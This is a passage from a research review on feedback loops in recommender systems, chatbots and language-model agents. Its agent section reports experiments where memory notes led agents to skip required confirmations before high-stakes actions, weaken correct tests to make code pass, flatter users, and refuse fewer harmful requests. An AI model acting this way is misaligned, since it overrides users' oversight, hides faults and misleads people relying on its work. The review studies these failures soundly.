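Swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in users, and it slowed learning when there was no outer process. Krueger and colleagues attribute the failure to the copies of the site becoming different over time, so that the best article in one copy is no longer the best in another. Some of the extra change may also have had a cause other than the revealed incentive, since swapping removes that incentive and should have reduced any change it caused.

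### Penalising changes in preferences

Hiding the incentive doesn't stop a recommender from changing its users by accident. Designers could instead measure the change and penalise it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before a new recommender reaches the public:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it infers their preferences and how those preferences move.
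2. Use the model to simulate how users would change under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers trust.
4. Train the recommender to stay close to the safe shifts.

They use two rough standards of safety. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences $u_0$. The other is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which they call natural and which gives preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. If $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$ and $u_t$ is the user's actual preferences by then, the penalised recommender maximises the expected value of

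$$\sum_t \left( x_t \cdot u_t + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}} \right)$$

Each product measures how much a person with those preferences would value the item. A recommender that changed its users' tastes could score well on the first product but not on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose choices were less random in some regions of taste than in others, so that moving users there increased engagement. The average totals, when the experimenters knew exactly how preferences changed, were:

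| Recommender | Value by actual preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items they would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, though a platform's owners might disagree.

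The penalised recommender was trained on the last two measures, so it was bound to do well on them, and its high scores are not evidence that its users were better off. The penalty still worked when the experimenters had to learn the users' behaviour from records, though the learned model made the unpenalised recommender look safer than it was. These results come from a simulation designed to contain an incentive to manipulate users, and real preferences are harder to infer from clicks than simulated ones.

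The standards for judging whether a recommender is safe are also questionable. A random feed changed the simulated users too, moving them in roughly the opposite direction from the long-term recommender. A standard based on people's initial preferences would classify learning to like jazz as damage.

### Which changes are legitimate

People's preferences change anyway, often for good reasons, so a penalty needs to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that no simple rule does this. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate every later exposure at +100.

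If the system evaluates each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, turning him into a conspiracy theorist becomes worthwhile from the third step onwards. If it evaluates every moment by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone, which seems right. But suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. It would then keep him one, and if he somehow lost interest, it would draw him back in. This is called *reward lock-in*. Retraining on Bob's current preferences might not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more conspiracy content.

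They compare eight such rules and find that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule permits a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system at all, and in Bob's case the only policy it permits is doing nothing.

Nobody has found the right formula, and no formula that uses only these ratings could distinguish education from manipulation. Suppose the same ratings described piano practice, which a person hates as a beginner and loves as a pianist. Many people would then approve of the influence. The ratings are identical in both cases, so the difference must lie in something else, such as whether the system deceived the person.

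A designer who shortens a recommender's horizon to hide one harmful incentive may expose users to another. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes users' trust in the site later, so a recommender trained only to get the next click will always choose it. One trained over a longer horizon can learn to avoid it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Experiments on real users

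*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) says that recommenders optimised for engagement produce polarization "as a byproduct of success". Results from experiments with real people are more mixed.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of the feedback loop. In the experiment, 1,534 American participants saw ten articles about the same event, clicked on one, and could say they would like or share it. Their responses changed the ranking that later participants saw. In the neutral version, everyone shared one ranking and each click earned an article one point. In the other version, left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had a separate ranking for each group, and an article earned 101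 points when someone clicked on it and said they would like or share it.

Under the second version, left- and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrists' clicking did not change significantly. An earlier experiment with 432 people helps explain why. People with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, versus 30–40% for everyone else, so their favourites rose in the rankings. An article also became about 9% more likely to get a click with each place it rose.

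Each participant saw only one list per topic, so the lasting effect in this experiment was on the rankings. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people read, not whether their opinions changed. They also changed personalisation and the reward for likes at the same time, though their simulations suggest that personalisation mattered more.

The best evidence for lasting changes in users comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of accounts they followed, for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed, on an index of views on policy and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched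 thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Hostility between supporters of the two parties didn't change.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because users kept following accounts they had found through it. Users who switched to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, and they would still see those accounts in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by comparing the two groups' chronological feeds after the experiment. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts for users who had switched to the algorithm than for the other group.

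This may also explain why an influential earlier experiment found no detectable effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. If the algorithm had already influenced whom these users followed, turning it off would not have undone that.

The asymmetry might also arise because people who choose the chronological feed respond differently to the algorithm. Only 24% of the participants on X had been using that feed, which they had to select themselves. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. The results also come from one platform, whose algorithm may reflect its owner's preferences as well as the pursuit of engagement.

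*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ranking social media posts differently could reduce hostility. It followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Some kept the normal ranking, while a browser extension gave the rest one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted compassionate posts and demoted insults.

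On average, the alternative rankings reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one fell by 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as it normally grows in two and a half years. In an earlier ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect of 2.1 points. The alternative rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes per person on Facebook but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change.

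These effects are small. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably weakened them, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if the change applied to all users, because people would also see less hostile posts from one another. But polarization was one of ten outcomes they had planned to test, and the result was significant only at the usual 5% level, so it could be due to chance. However, the estimates for all five alternatives pointed in the same direction.

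### Users' own choices

A user's feed may narrow over the years because the algorithm pushed them in that direction, or simply because they found what they like. Viewing records can't distinguish these explanations, because the user's choices depend on what the algorithm offers, which in turn depends on their earlier choices.

One approach is to replace the user's choices with a fixed rule. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots the YouTube histories of real people and had them follow the site's recommendations. *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that the bots saw less partisan content on average than the people they copied. The recommendations beside each video became moderate after about 30 videos. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes one of the researchers as concluding that people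 would probably see less radical content if they followed the algorithm at random.

The comparison is good evidence that partisan viewers were seeking out partisan videos. But a bot has no tastes to change, so the comparison can't show whether years of recommendations helped form the tastes of the person the bot copied.

Another approach is to assign people to algorithms at random and let them choose freely from the recommendations. Both groups then have similar numbers of people with partisan tastes, so any difference between the groups comes from the algorithm, including its effect on their later choices. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) did this in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, using a copy of YouTube they built. Participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, with recommendations that were either balanced or slanted towards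 the side of the video they had just watched. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their opinions.

The final version, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reached the same conclusion from four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, who watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania. This is strong evidence that one evening of slanted recommendations does not radicalise ordinary viewers. It is much weaker evidence about slow changes, and Liu and colleagues say their design does not address long-term exposure.

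A study of lasting change would need to randomly assign users to one of two feeds for months, then give both groups the same feed. If the groups still behaved differently, the algorithm would have changed the users or their accounts, and not just the posts they were shown. The comparison of chronological feeds on X comes close to this design.

Testing for the incentive that Krueger and colleagues describe would be harder. A platform would have to train two recommenders to the same accuracy, one for immediate clicks and one for long-term engagement, and compare how much each changed its users' preferences. None of these field experiments varied the training method this way, so we can't tell from them whether a recommender changed its users because doing so raised its score.

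## Chatbots and the beliefs of the people who use them

A chatbot, unlike a recommender system, writes its own answers, and its developer may train the next version on what users write back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this feedback loop could lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs.

Suppose many parents wrongly believe that sugar makes children hyperactive. A language model learns the claim from their writing and repeats it to a parent who only half believed it. The parent takes the answer as independent confirmation and mentions it on a forum, and the next model learns from the forum. People have become more confident without any new evidence. Qiu and colleagues predict that alternative views will fade and that people will become too confident for new evidence to change their minds.

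### Counting the same evidence twice

In the formal model, a group of people and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown number. Suppose ten commuters want to know how long a bus journey takes. In each round, every commuter takes the bus once, tells the chatbot their current estimate and how confident they are, and hears the chatbot's estimate. We can measure confidence as a number of journeys, so someone who has timed four journeys and heard nothing else has a confidence of 4.

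Each commuter weights the two sources by confidence:

$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{p\,m + \lambda_2\,q\,b}{p + \lambda_2\,q}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the commuter's own $p$ journeys, $b$ is the chatbot's estimate, $q$ is the confidence it reports, and $\lambda_2$ is the commuter's trust in the chatbot. Trust of 1 means accepting the reported confidence in full, and trust of 0.5 means halving it. The commuter's new confidence is $p + \lambda_2 q$. The chatbot combines the commuters' estimates in the same way, with trust $\lambda_1$.

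The mistake is to treat $b$ as fresh evidence. It already includes the commuter's earlier journeys, so the commuter counts them again, and the chatbot counts them once more in the next round. Qiu and colleagues prove that a group of $n$ users settles on a false value if

$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

and on the true one otherwise. (Their theorem as printed refers to the average of each user's own observations, which always approaches the truth, but the proof concerns the combined estimate.)

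The table shows each commuter's confidence in a simplified version, where the chatbot takes no journeys itself and the two kinds of trust are equal:

| Round | Own journeys | Confidence if trust is 0.3 | Confidence if trust is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 34 |
| 10 | 10 | 41 | 468 |
| 20 | 20 | 121 | about 53,700 |

With trust of 0.3, $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is 0.9, and by round 20 confidence is still below 200, the total number of journeys the ten commuters have made. With trust of 0.4, $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is 1.6, and confidence grows so fast that by round 20 a commuter's own journeys make up less than a thousandth of the total weight.

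In the theorem, "false" means only that the value is not exactly right, so the group's error could be small or large. In the second case, three quarters of the final estimate comes from the first three rounds. If a single journey typically differs from the true average by 10 minutes, the group's estimate will typically be off by about a minute and a half, which would matter little to most commuters. The greater danger is that the group can barely learn from later journeys. If roadworks added 20 minutes to every journey from round 11 onwards, the group's estimate would eventually rise by only about 11 seconds. The model also treats people's errors as independent. If everyone's early observations were wrong in the same direction, the group's estimate would keep that error too.

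Qiu and colleagues call their condition for lock-in relatively weak, because with 100 users both kinds of trust need only exceed 0.1. But this assumes that the chatbot adds up its users' confidence, so that a thousand people repeating a claim make the chatbot a hundred times as sure as ten people would. If it averaged their confidence, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/n$, and lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. They acknowledge part of the problem, noting that a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

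### Simulated users

They then replaced the equations with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano each held an opinion on a question from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline will be good for young people. Another copy played a trusted authority, which read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. The simulated users then revised their views, and the cycle repeated.

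On all four topics, the opinions converged to around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, opinions on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier from the US Supreme Court started in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and ended clustered around 0.9.

Some convergence is unsurprising when everyone keeps consulting the same summary and no new evidence arrives. The move to an extreme is harder to explain. If the authority had only averaged the opinions, the group would have ended near 0.5, so the language models must have contributed to the shift. Qiu and colleagues mention that such models favour popular views, which may partly explain it.

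It is also doubtful that these simulated users change their minds as people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gave 391 people sets of three messages from the same forum, ran the same procedure with language models, and found that the models struggled to reproduce how people's beliefs changed. The simulated users therefore show that the loop can work among language models, but they are weak evidence about people.

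### What the chat logs show

To get evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over about a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "meditation", and an algorithm to arrange the concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

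Their measure, *lineage diversity*, takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|\,/\,|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

$|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and $|T_{uv}|$ is the number on the smallest branch shared by concepts $u$ and $v$. $D$ ranges from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when every pair is unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, $D$ is 0.5 if the smallest branch shared by each pair holds a thousand.

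This measure is very sensitive to repetition. If one concept made up a tenth of all mentions and everything else was unrelated, only 1% of pairs would match, but $D$ would fall from 1 to 0.33. A single big news story could therefore lower $D$ sharply. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by removing many conversations that began with the same text and by repeating their tests with other measures.

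On the main measure, diversity fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The stronger evidence comes from three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Qiu and colleagues fitted a curve to the data on each side of each date and tested whether the trend bent suddenly, since most other influences would change it gradually. On the main measure, it bent downwards all three times. The results for the last GPT-3.5 update were less consistent with other measures or selections of the data. Four of the six analyses showed no significant downward bend, and one of those four pointed towards an upward bend.

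The aggregate results could reflect a change in who was using the site, so Qiu and colleagues also followed some of the heaviest users over time, adjusting for language, message length and other factors. All six analyses found lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The main analysis, based on 181 users, had a p-value of 0.07, so the data are consistent with no effect. The estimated loss was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation per update, judging by the variation that their regression leaves unexplained.

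The analysis recorded topics rather than opinions, so even a clear fall in diversity would not show that people's beliefs had converged. Two users who argued opposite sides of the abortion debate would both count as mentioning abortion. Someone could also become certain of a false belief while asking about a wider range of subjects.

The updates might have reduced diversity without any feedback from users' beliefs. A new version may be better at some tasks, refuse certain questions or attract people who want to try a particular use. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have divided their work between the cheaper and the more capable model, though they doubt that this explains the difference for moral and political concepts. They also assume that each version had learned from recent users, but no one can tell from the logs what OpenAI trained it on. Qiu and colleagues write in a workshop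 abstract that a loss of diversity in ChatGPT data prompted the hypothesis, so it was not independent of this kind of evidence.

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that changes in the length of texts can make it look as if people's writing is becoming more alike. Liu had previously found that conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The measure compared texts by turning each one into a list of numbers, but longer texts score as more alike whatever they are about. The comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped, which looked like a new trend towards similarity. When Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained. A similar test fully reproduced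 an apparent loss of diversity on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

This does not refute the results of Qiu and colleagues, because WildChat's concept tree is a different kind of measure and the analysis of heavy users adjusted for length. But a trend can bend simply because the amount people type changes, and Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence.

### Does talking to a chatbot make opinions more alike?

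In an experiment reported in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models for about ten minutes. Most discussed policies such as tax reform, while a control group talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

The spread of their opinions, measured as a standard deviation on a 0-to-10 scale, grew by about 0.1. The difference from the control group was not quite significant (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have affected it. In earlier experiments where groups of citizens discussed the same policies with one another, the spread shrank by 0.13. A chatbot can therefore change many people's minds without bringing their opinions closer together, at least in a single conversation.

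In other experiments, the chatbot changed its position more than the person did. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, studied 266 people's opinions on controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some people read a fixed statement, and the rest debated either a standard chatbot or one that had information about their background. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbots moved towards the user's side. Both shifts were larger with the personalised chatbot. This looks more like chatbots adapting to each user than pulling everyone towards the same view, although a person could still mistake a chatbot's agreement for evidence that they are right.

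The direction of a chatbot's influence also depends on how it is set up. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) assigned people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to a chatbot that argued either for or against it, and found that the chatbots could talk people into believing it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) used similar conversations to talk people out of theories that were still forming.

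Disagreement from a chatbot seems to help reduce polarization. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot posed as a supporter of one party. Conversations reduced polarization when the chatbot defied expectations by disagreeing with a supporter of its own party or agreeing with a supporter of the other. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that, among people who argued for their own view, those with an AI partner moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the opposing view than those without one. When people had to argue for the view they opposed, the AI partner made no difference.

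None of these experiments tests the whole loop, because nobody retrained the models on what participants said afterwards. To test the whole loop, a developer could randomly assign users to one of two models for several months, retrain only one of them on its own users' messages, and regularly survey both groups' opinions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are best placed to run randomised studies, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

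### Writing that converges

The evidence of convergence is stronger for what people write with a chatbot's help. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among heavy users. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

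Their second experiment avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked models from three companies to revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while all three models made larger changes that pushed the essays in the same direction. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models altered the meaning. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, and a model correcting the grammar added that it would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently.

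Scientific writing may be changing in a similar way. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that the abstracts of research papers now carry fewer clues to their authors' native languages than before language models were common. Asking one model to rewrite every abstract weakened the clues further. The paper treats that result as an upper limit, because many researchers don't use these tools and others use them only for some passages.

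Text can become more uniform while the people writing it continue to disagree. Developers train models on text, not private opinions, so the next model could learn from a narrower range of views than people hold, even if writers haven't changed their minds. Only the second half of the loop, in which the model's answers change people's beliefs, depends on readers taking the text as evidence.

### Epistemic niches

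People can also become attached to a belief through the sources they choose. An *epistemic niche* is an information environment that sustains the beliefs that shaped it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes how accepting a belief changes whom people talk to, which sources they trust and what they count as good evidence. These changes affect which ideas they encounter and accept later. For example, someone who decides that doctors are dishonest may leave a mainstream health forum for one that shares this suspicion, where the next claim against doctors sounds more plausible.

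A personalised chatbot could become part of such a niche if it remembered the user's views and adapted its answers to them. Jansson suggests that filtering by AI may split people into many small niches, but could also make culture more uniform or help people combine ideas in new ways. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

Their equation suggests that personalisation has two opposing effects. Ten commuters with trust of 0.4 exceed the threshold of 1 if they share a chatbot. If each has a separate chatbot that learns only from them, $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is 0.16, far below the threshold. A false belief could then take hold only if the commuter or the chatbot trusted the other more than itself. But the larger shifts that Jiang and colleagues found suggest that personalisation may also increase trust on both sides. Differences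 between people would then survive, but each person would become harder to persuade.

Competition between chatbots should also weaken the loop, but it offers little protection against a mistake if the chatbots share the same leanings. If the ten commuters split evenly between two chatbots that never learned from each other, each group's figure would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, below the threshold. In practice, rival models learn from much of the same text. The six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested came from different companies but influenced people in much the same way, and the three that revised the student essays shifted them in the same direction.

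Outside information is the most obvious remedy, but more of it isn't always enough. The commuters in the example keep taking the bus, but repeated reports far outweigh what they learn from new journeys. People and chatbots also need to recognise when a report only repeats something they have already counted. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained language models to give less weight to such reports. In a simulation, people repeated a model's claims back to it more often when the model was more confident and when they trusted it more. The training reduced errors, including the drift caused by feedback, by 65–77% on average in one family of models and 79–91% in another. The tests did not label real rumours or real people's posts. On the open web, it is often impossible to tell whether two people who make the same claim both checked it or both asked the same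 chatbot.

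## Language-model agents that meet the results of their own earlier work

In the loop between people and chatbots, the model changes when its developer retrains it. A language-model agent uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The agent's earlier work can affect its later behavior even if the model's parameters, or weights, never change. This is because the model responds to the text it receives, which often includes files the agent wrote, messages it posted and notes it saved for next time.

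Suppose an agent tidies a company's shared folder on Monday and saves a note that the user dislikes requests for permission. On Tuesday the same model starts a new session, reads the note and deletes a customer database without asking. This is a form of stigmergy, in which traces of earlier work guide later work, as when termites respond to scented soil. The agent has little inertia, because one line of text can change what it does, but that line stays in place until someone removes it.

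### Notes from harmless chores

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes from harmless work can cause harm later. In the first stage of their main experiment, an agent worked on one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote itself a note.

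In the second stage, the same model started a new session in which it could see the note, and it received a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as changing a company's payment settings. In some tasks, the model would find a reason to ask the user before going ahead if it looked around. In others, it could find a problem by making an optional check, without involving the user. A language model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

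The other experiments had the same two stages but different notes. Some users asked for kindness after a painful event, and others complained that uncritical feedback had let them down. The agent then judged poems or arguments. In the last experiment, the agent repaired out-of-date software tests and then faced tests that it could pass only by violating the program's specification. The table gives one result from each:

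| What the note came from | What the agent did later | Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user who didn't want to confirm chores | Took a high-stakes action without the required check | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 66–81% |
| A user who wanted kindness | Preferred the user's weaker poem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| A user hurt by uncritical feedback | Found flaws in a sound argument | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
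| Repairs to out-of-date tests | Cheated to pass a test | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |

The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in 35–58% of the high-stakes episodes, and notes about test repairs barely affected how often Claude Fable 5 cheated. The permission notes all came from coding, but they did about as much damage in everyday tasks as in coding tasks.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The agent may write a note that is broader than what the user said, or it may apply an accurate record too widely. For the first, suppose that acting without asking is right in the original context $c_0$ and harmful everywhere else. If the note omits the context and the agent follows it exactly, the share of later tasks $x$ on which it does harm rises from zero to

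$$P(x \neq c_0)$$

If one later task in ten resembles the original chore, the agent will do harm on the other nine.

Most of the notes omitted the context. Across five models, 69–94% of the permission notes stated a standing rule. A judge compared 599 notes with the instructions behind them and rated 93% as broader than the instructions. The result was similar for a request to prioritise speed on one chore, which only 32 of 575 notes tied to that chore.

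But better notes would not solve the whole problem. When Liang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, the models still acted unsafely in 10–60% of episodes. The breadth of a note didn't reliably predict how much harm it would do, so someone reading an agent's notes may not be able to tell which are dangerous.

The experiment with software tests comes closest to an agent altering its own environment. The agent first worked through up to ten sessions in which the program was correct and its test was out of date, so updating the test was the right repair. During these sessions it kept its own note, where it often recorded a rule to update the test whenever the test and program disagreed. Liang and colleagues then used 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program had a broken safeguard. In one case, a permission check gave administrator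 rights to an unknown role. The notes led agents to weaken the test so that it no longer caught the fault.

A weakened test outlasts the note that caused it. Even if someone deleted the note, the next agent or programmer to open the project would see every test passing and have no reason to look for a fault. The agent's fit, measured by tests passed, has improved, but the software has become less safe.

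These percentages don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Liang and colleagues chose later tasks outside the proper scope of the notes and loaded all the notes automatically, whereas a real agent might never retrieve them. The agents also couldn't write new notes during the later tasks, so the experiments show that an agent's earlier work can misdirect it, but not that the misdirected behaviour then strengthens itself.

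### Memory that survives a reset

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original instructions corrects drift in its behaviour. The agent, built on GPT-4.1-mini, read a description of its own character before each task. The original description called for careful answers that admitted uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for brisk, decisive answers. The agent then dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose what to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the agent's memories.

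Another model scored how brisk and decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The average was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 with the new one, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that survived was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

It is unclear what caused the lasting change. The users rewarded speed, so an agent with the original description might have stored much the same memories. Tallam would have had to run the same conversations with that description to find out. The experiment was also very small, with five tasks and one family of models. But it shows that restoring the part of an agent that people can easily read may not restore its behaviour. A full reset was still easy in this case, because deleting the memories as well would have returned the agent to its starting condition.

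Some agents build up memories to improve. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the agent stores runs that received good feedback and retrieves the most similar ones when it gets a new task. Suppose a customer-service agent gets a top rating after granting a refund. It may retrieve that conversation for the next complaint, grant another refund and store another success. After a few weeks, its memory would contain many examples of refunds and few of anything else, even if most of the later customers only wanted an explanation.

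*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured a side effect of this kind of learning. A coding agent collected strategies from its earlier work, without any change to its weights, and the experimenters then tested it with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell by 45%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded (the attack success rate) rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The most likely explanation is that a memory full of completed tasks makes completing the next one seem normal to the agent, but ruling out a simpler effect of long prompts would require a comparison with unrelated text of the same length.

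Continued adaptation can also correct an outdated habit. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) simulates a body that searches a dish for food, steered by a controller with only 20 parameters. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When it expires, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body. Halfway through one experiment, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food sensors. A controller that had stopped adapting steered away from the food, while a population that was still adapting developed a new response.

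In another of these worlds, the controllers kept the body just inside the feeding area with a constant backward push that didn't use the sensors. Steering by the sensors would have worked better, but the push was easier to find. These controllers are far simpler than a language model, and Shkolnikov's proposal to combine the two remains untested. Still, the controllers that did badly after the swap soon died out, whereas nothing in Liang and colleagues' experiments with note-taking agents removed a note that had led to a bad decision.

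### The software that coding assistants favour

Much of coding agents' work ends up in software that other people use. When a programmer asks for a web server without saying how to build it, the agent has to choose a programming language and libraries (packages of ready-made code). If agents favour what is already popular, their choices could make it more popular still, and the next generation of models would learn from the resulting code.

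The first step in this argument has good evidence. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks that named no library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. NumPy, an established library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. When asked to start a web server project, the models used the older library Flask in 88% of answers and FastAPI in 9%, although FastAPI had been gaining user endorsements much faster on the code-sharing site GitHub.

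The models also overused Python. Twist and colleagues gave them five projects for which faster languages are usually better, such as a trading platform that must respond almost instantly. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model chose Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. When the researchers asked the same models which language would be best for each project, a model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. The preference for Python therefore seems to come more from habit than from a judgement about the project.

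Assistants are also better at writing code in popular languages. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80% on the first attempt in Python, but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, which are much less common. Popularity doesn't fully explain the differences, since the same model did better in Go (77%) and Rust (71%) than in C (68%), which ranks above both in the popularity index they used. When they had assistants build whole applications, those built with mainstream tools typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while those built with niche tools often needed five to ten.

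Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and current models would solve far more of these problems, so the gaps may have narrowed. But more recent models also tend to choose older software. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that the library versions models specify typically came out 9 to 31 months before the models' training data ends. Qwen3.5-397B's training data runs to January 2026, but its median choice was a version from June 2023. A version that has been out for years appears in far more documentation and code than one released last month, so it is more common in the training data.

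There is much weaker evidence that these preferences then change what programmers adopt. Gu and colleagues infer this from the extra work that a niche language now involves, and they acknowledge that how to separate the effect of AI from the advantages popular languages already had is an open question. Popular languages had more tutorials, libraries and job openings long before coding assistants existed.

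By contrast, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) reports that generative AI increases the number of new libraries and combinations of libraries that programmers use. Overall diversity could still fall. If a thousand programmers each try two unfamiliar libraries, and their assistants all suggest the same two, each programmer uses a wider range of libraries, but niche alternatives make up a smaller share of total use.

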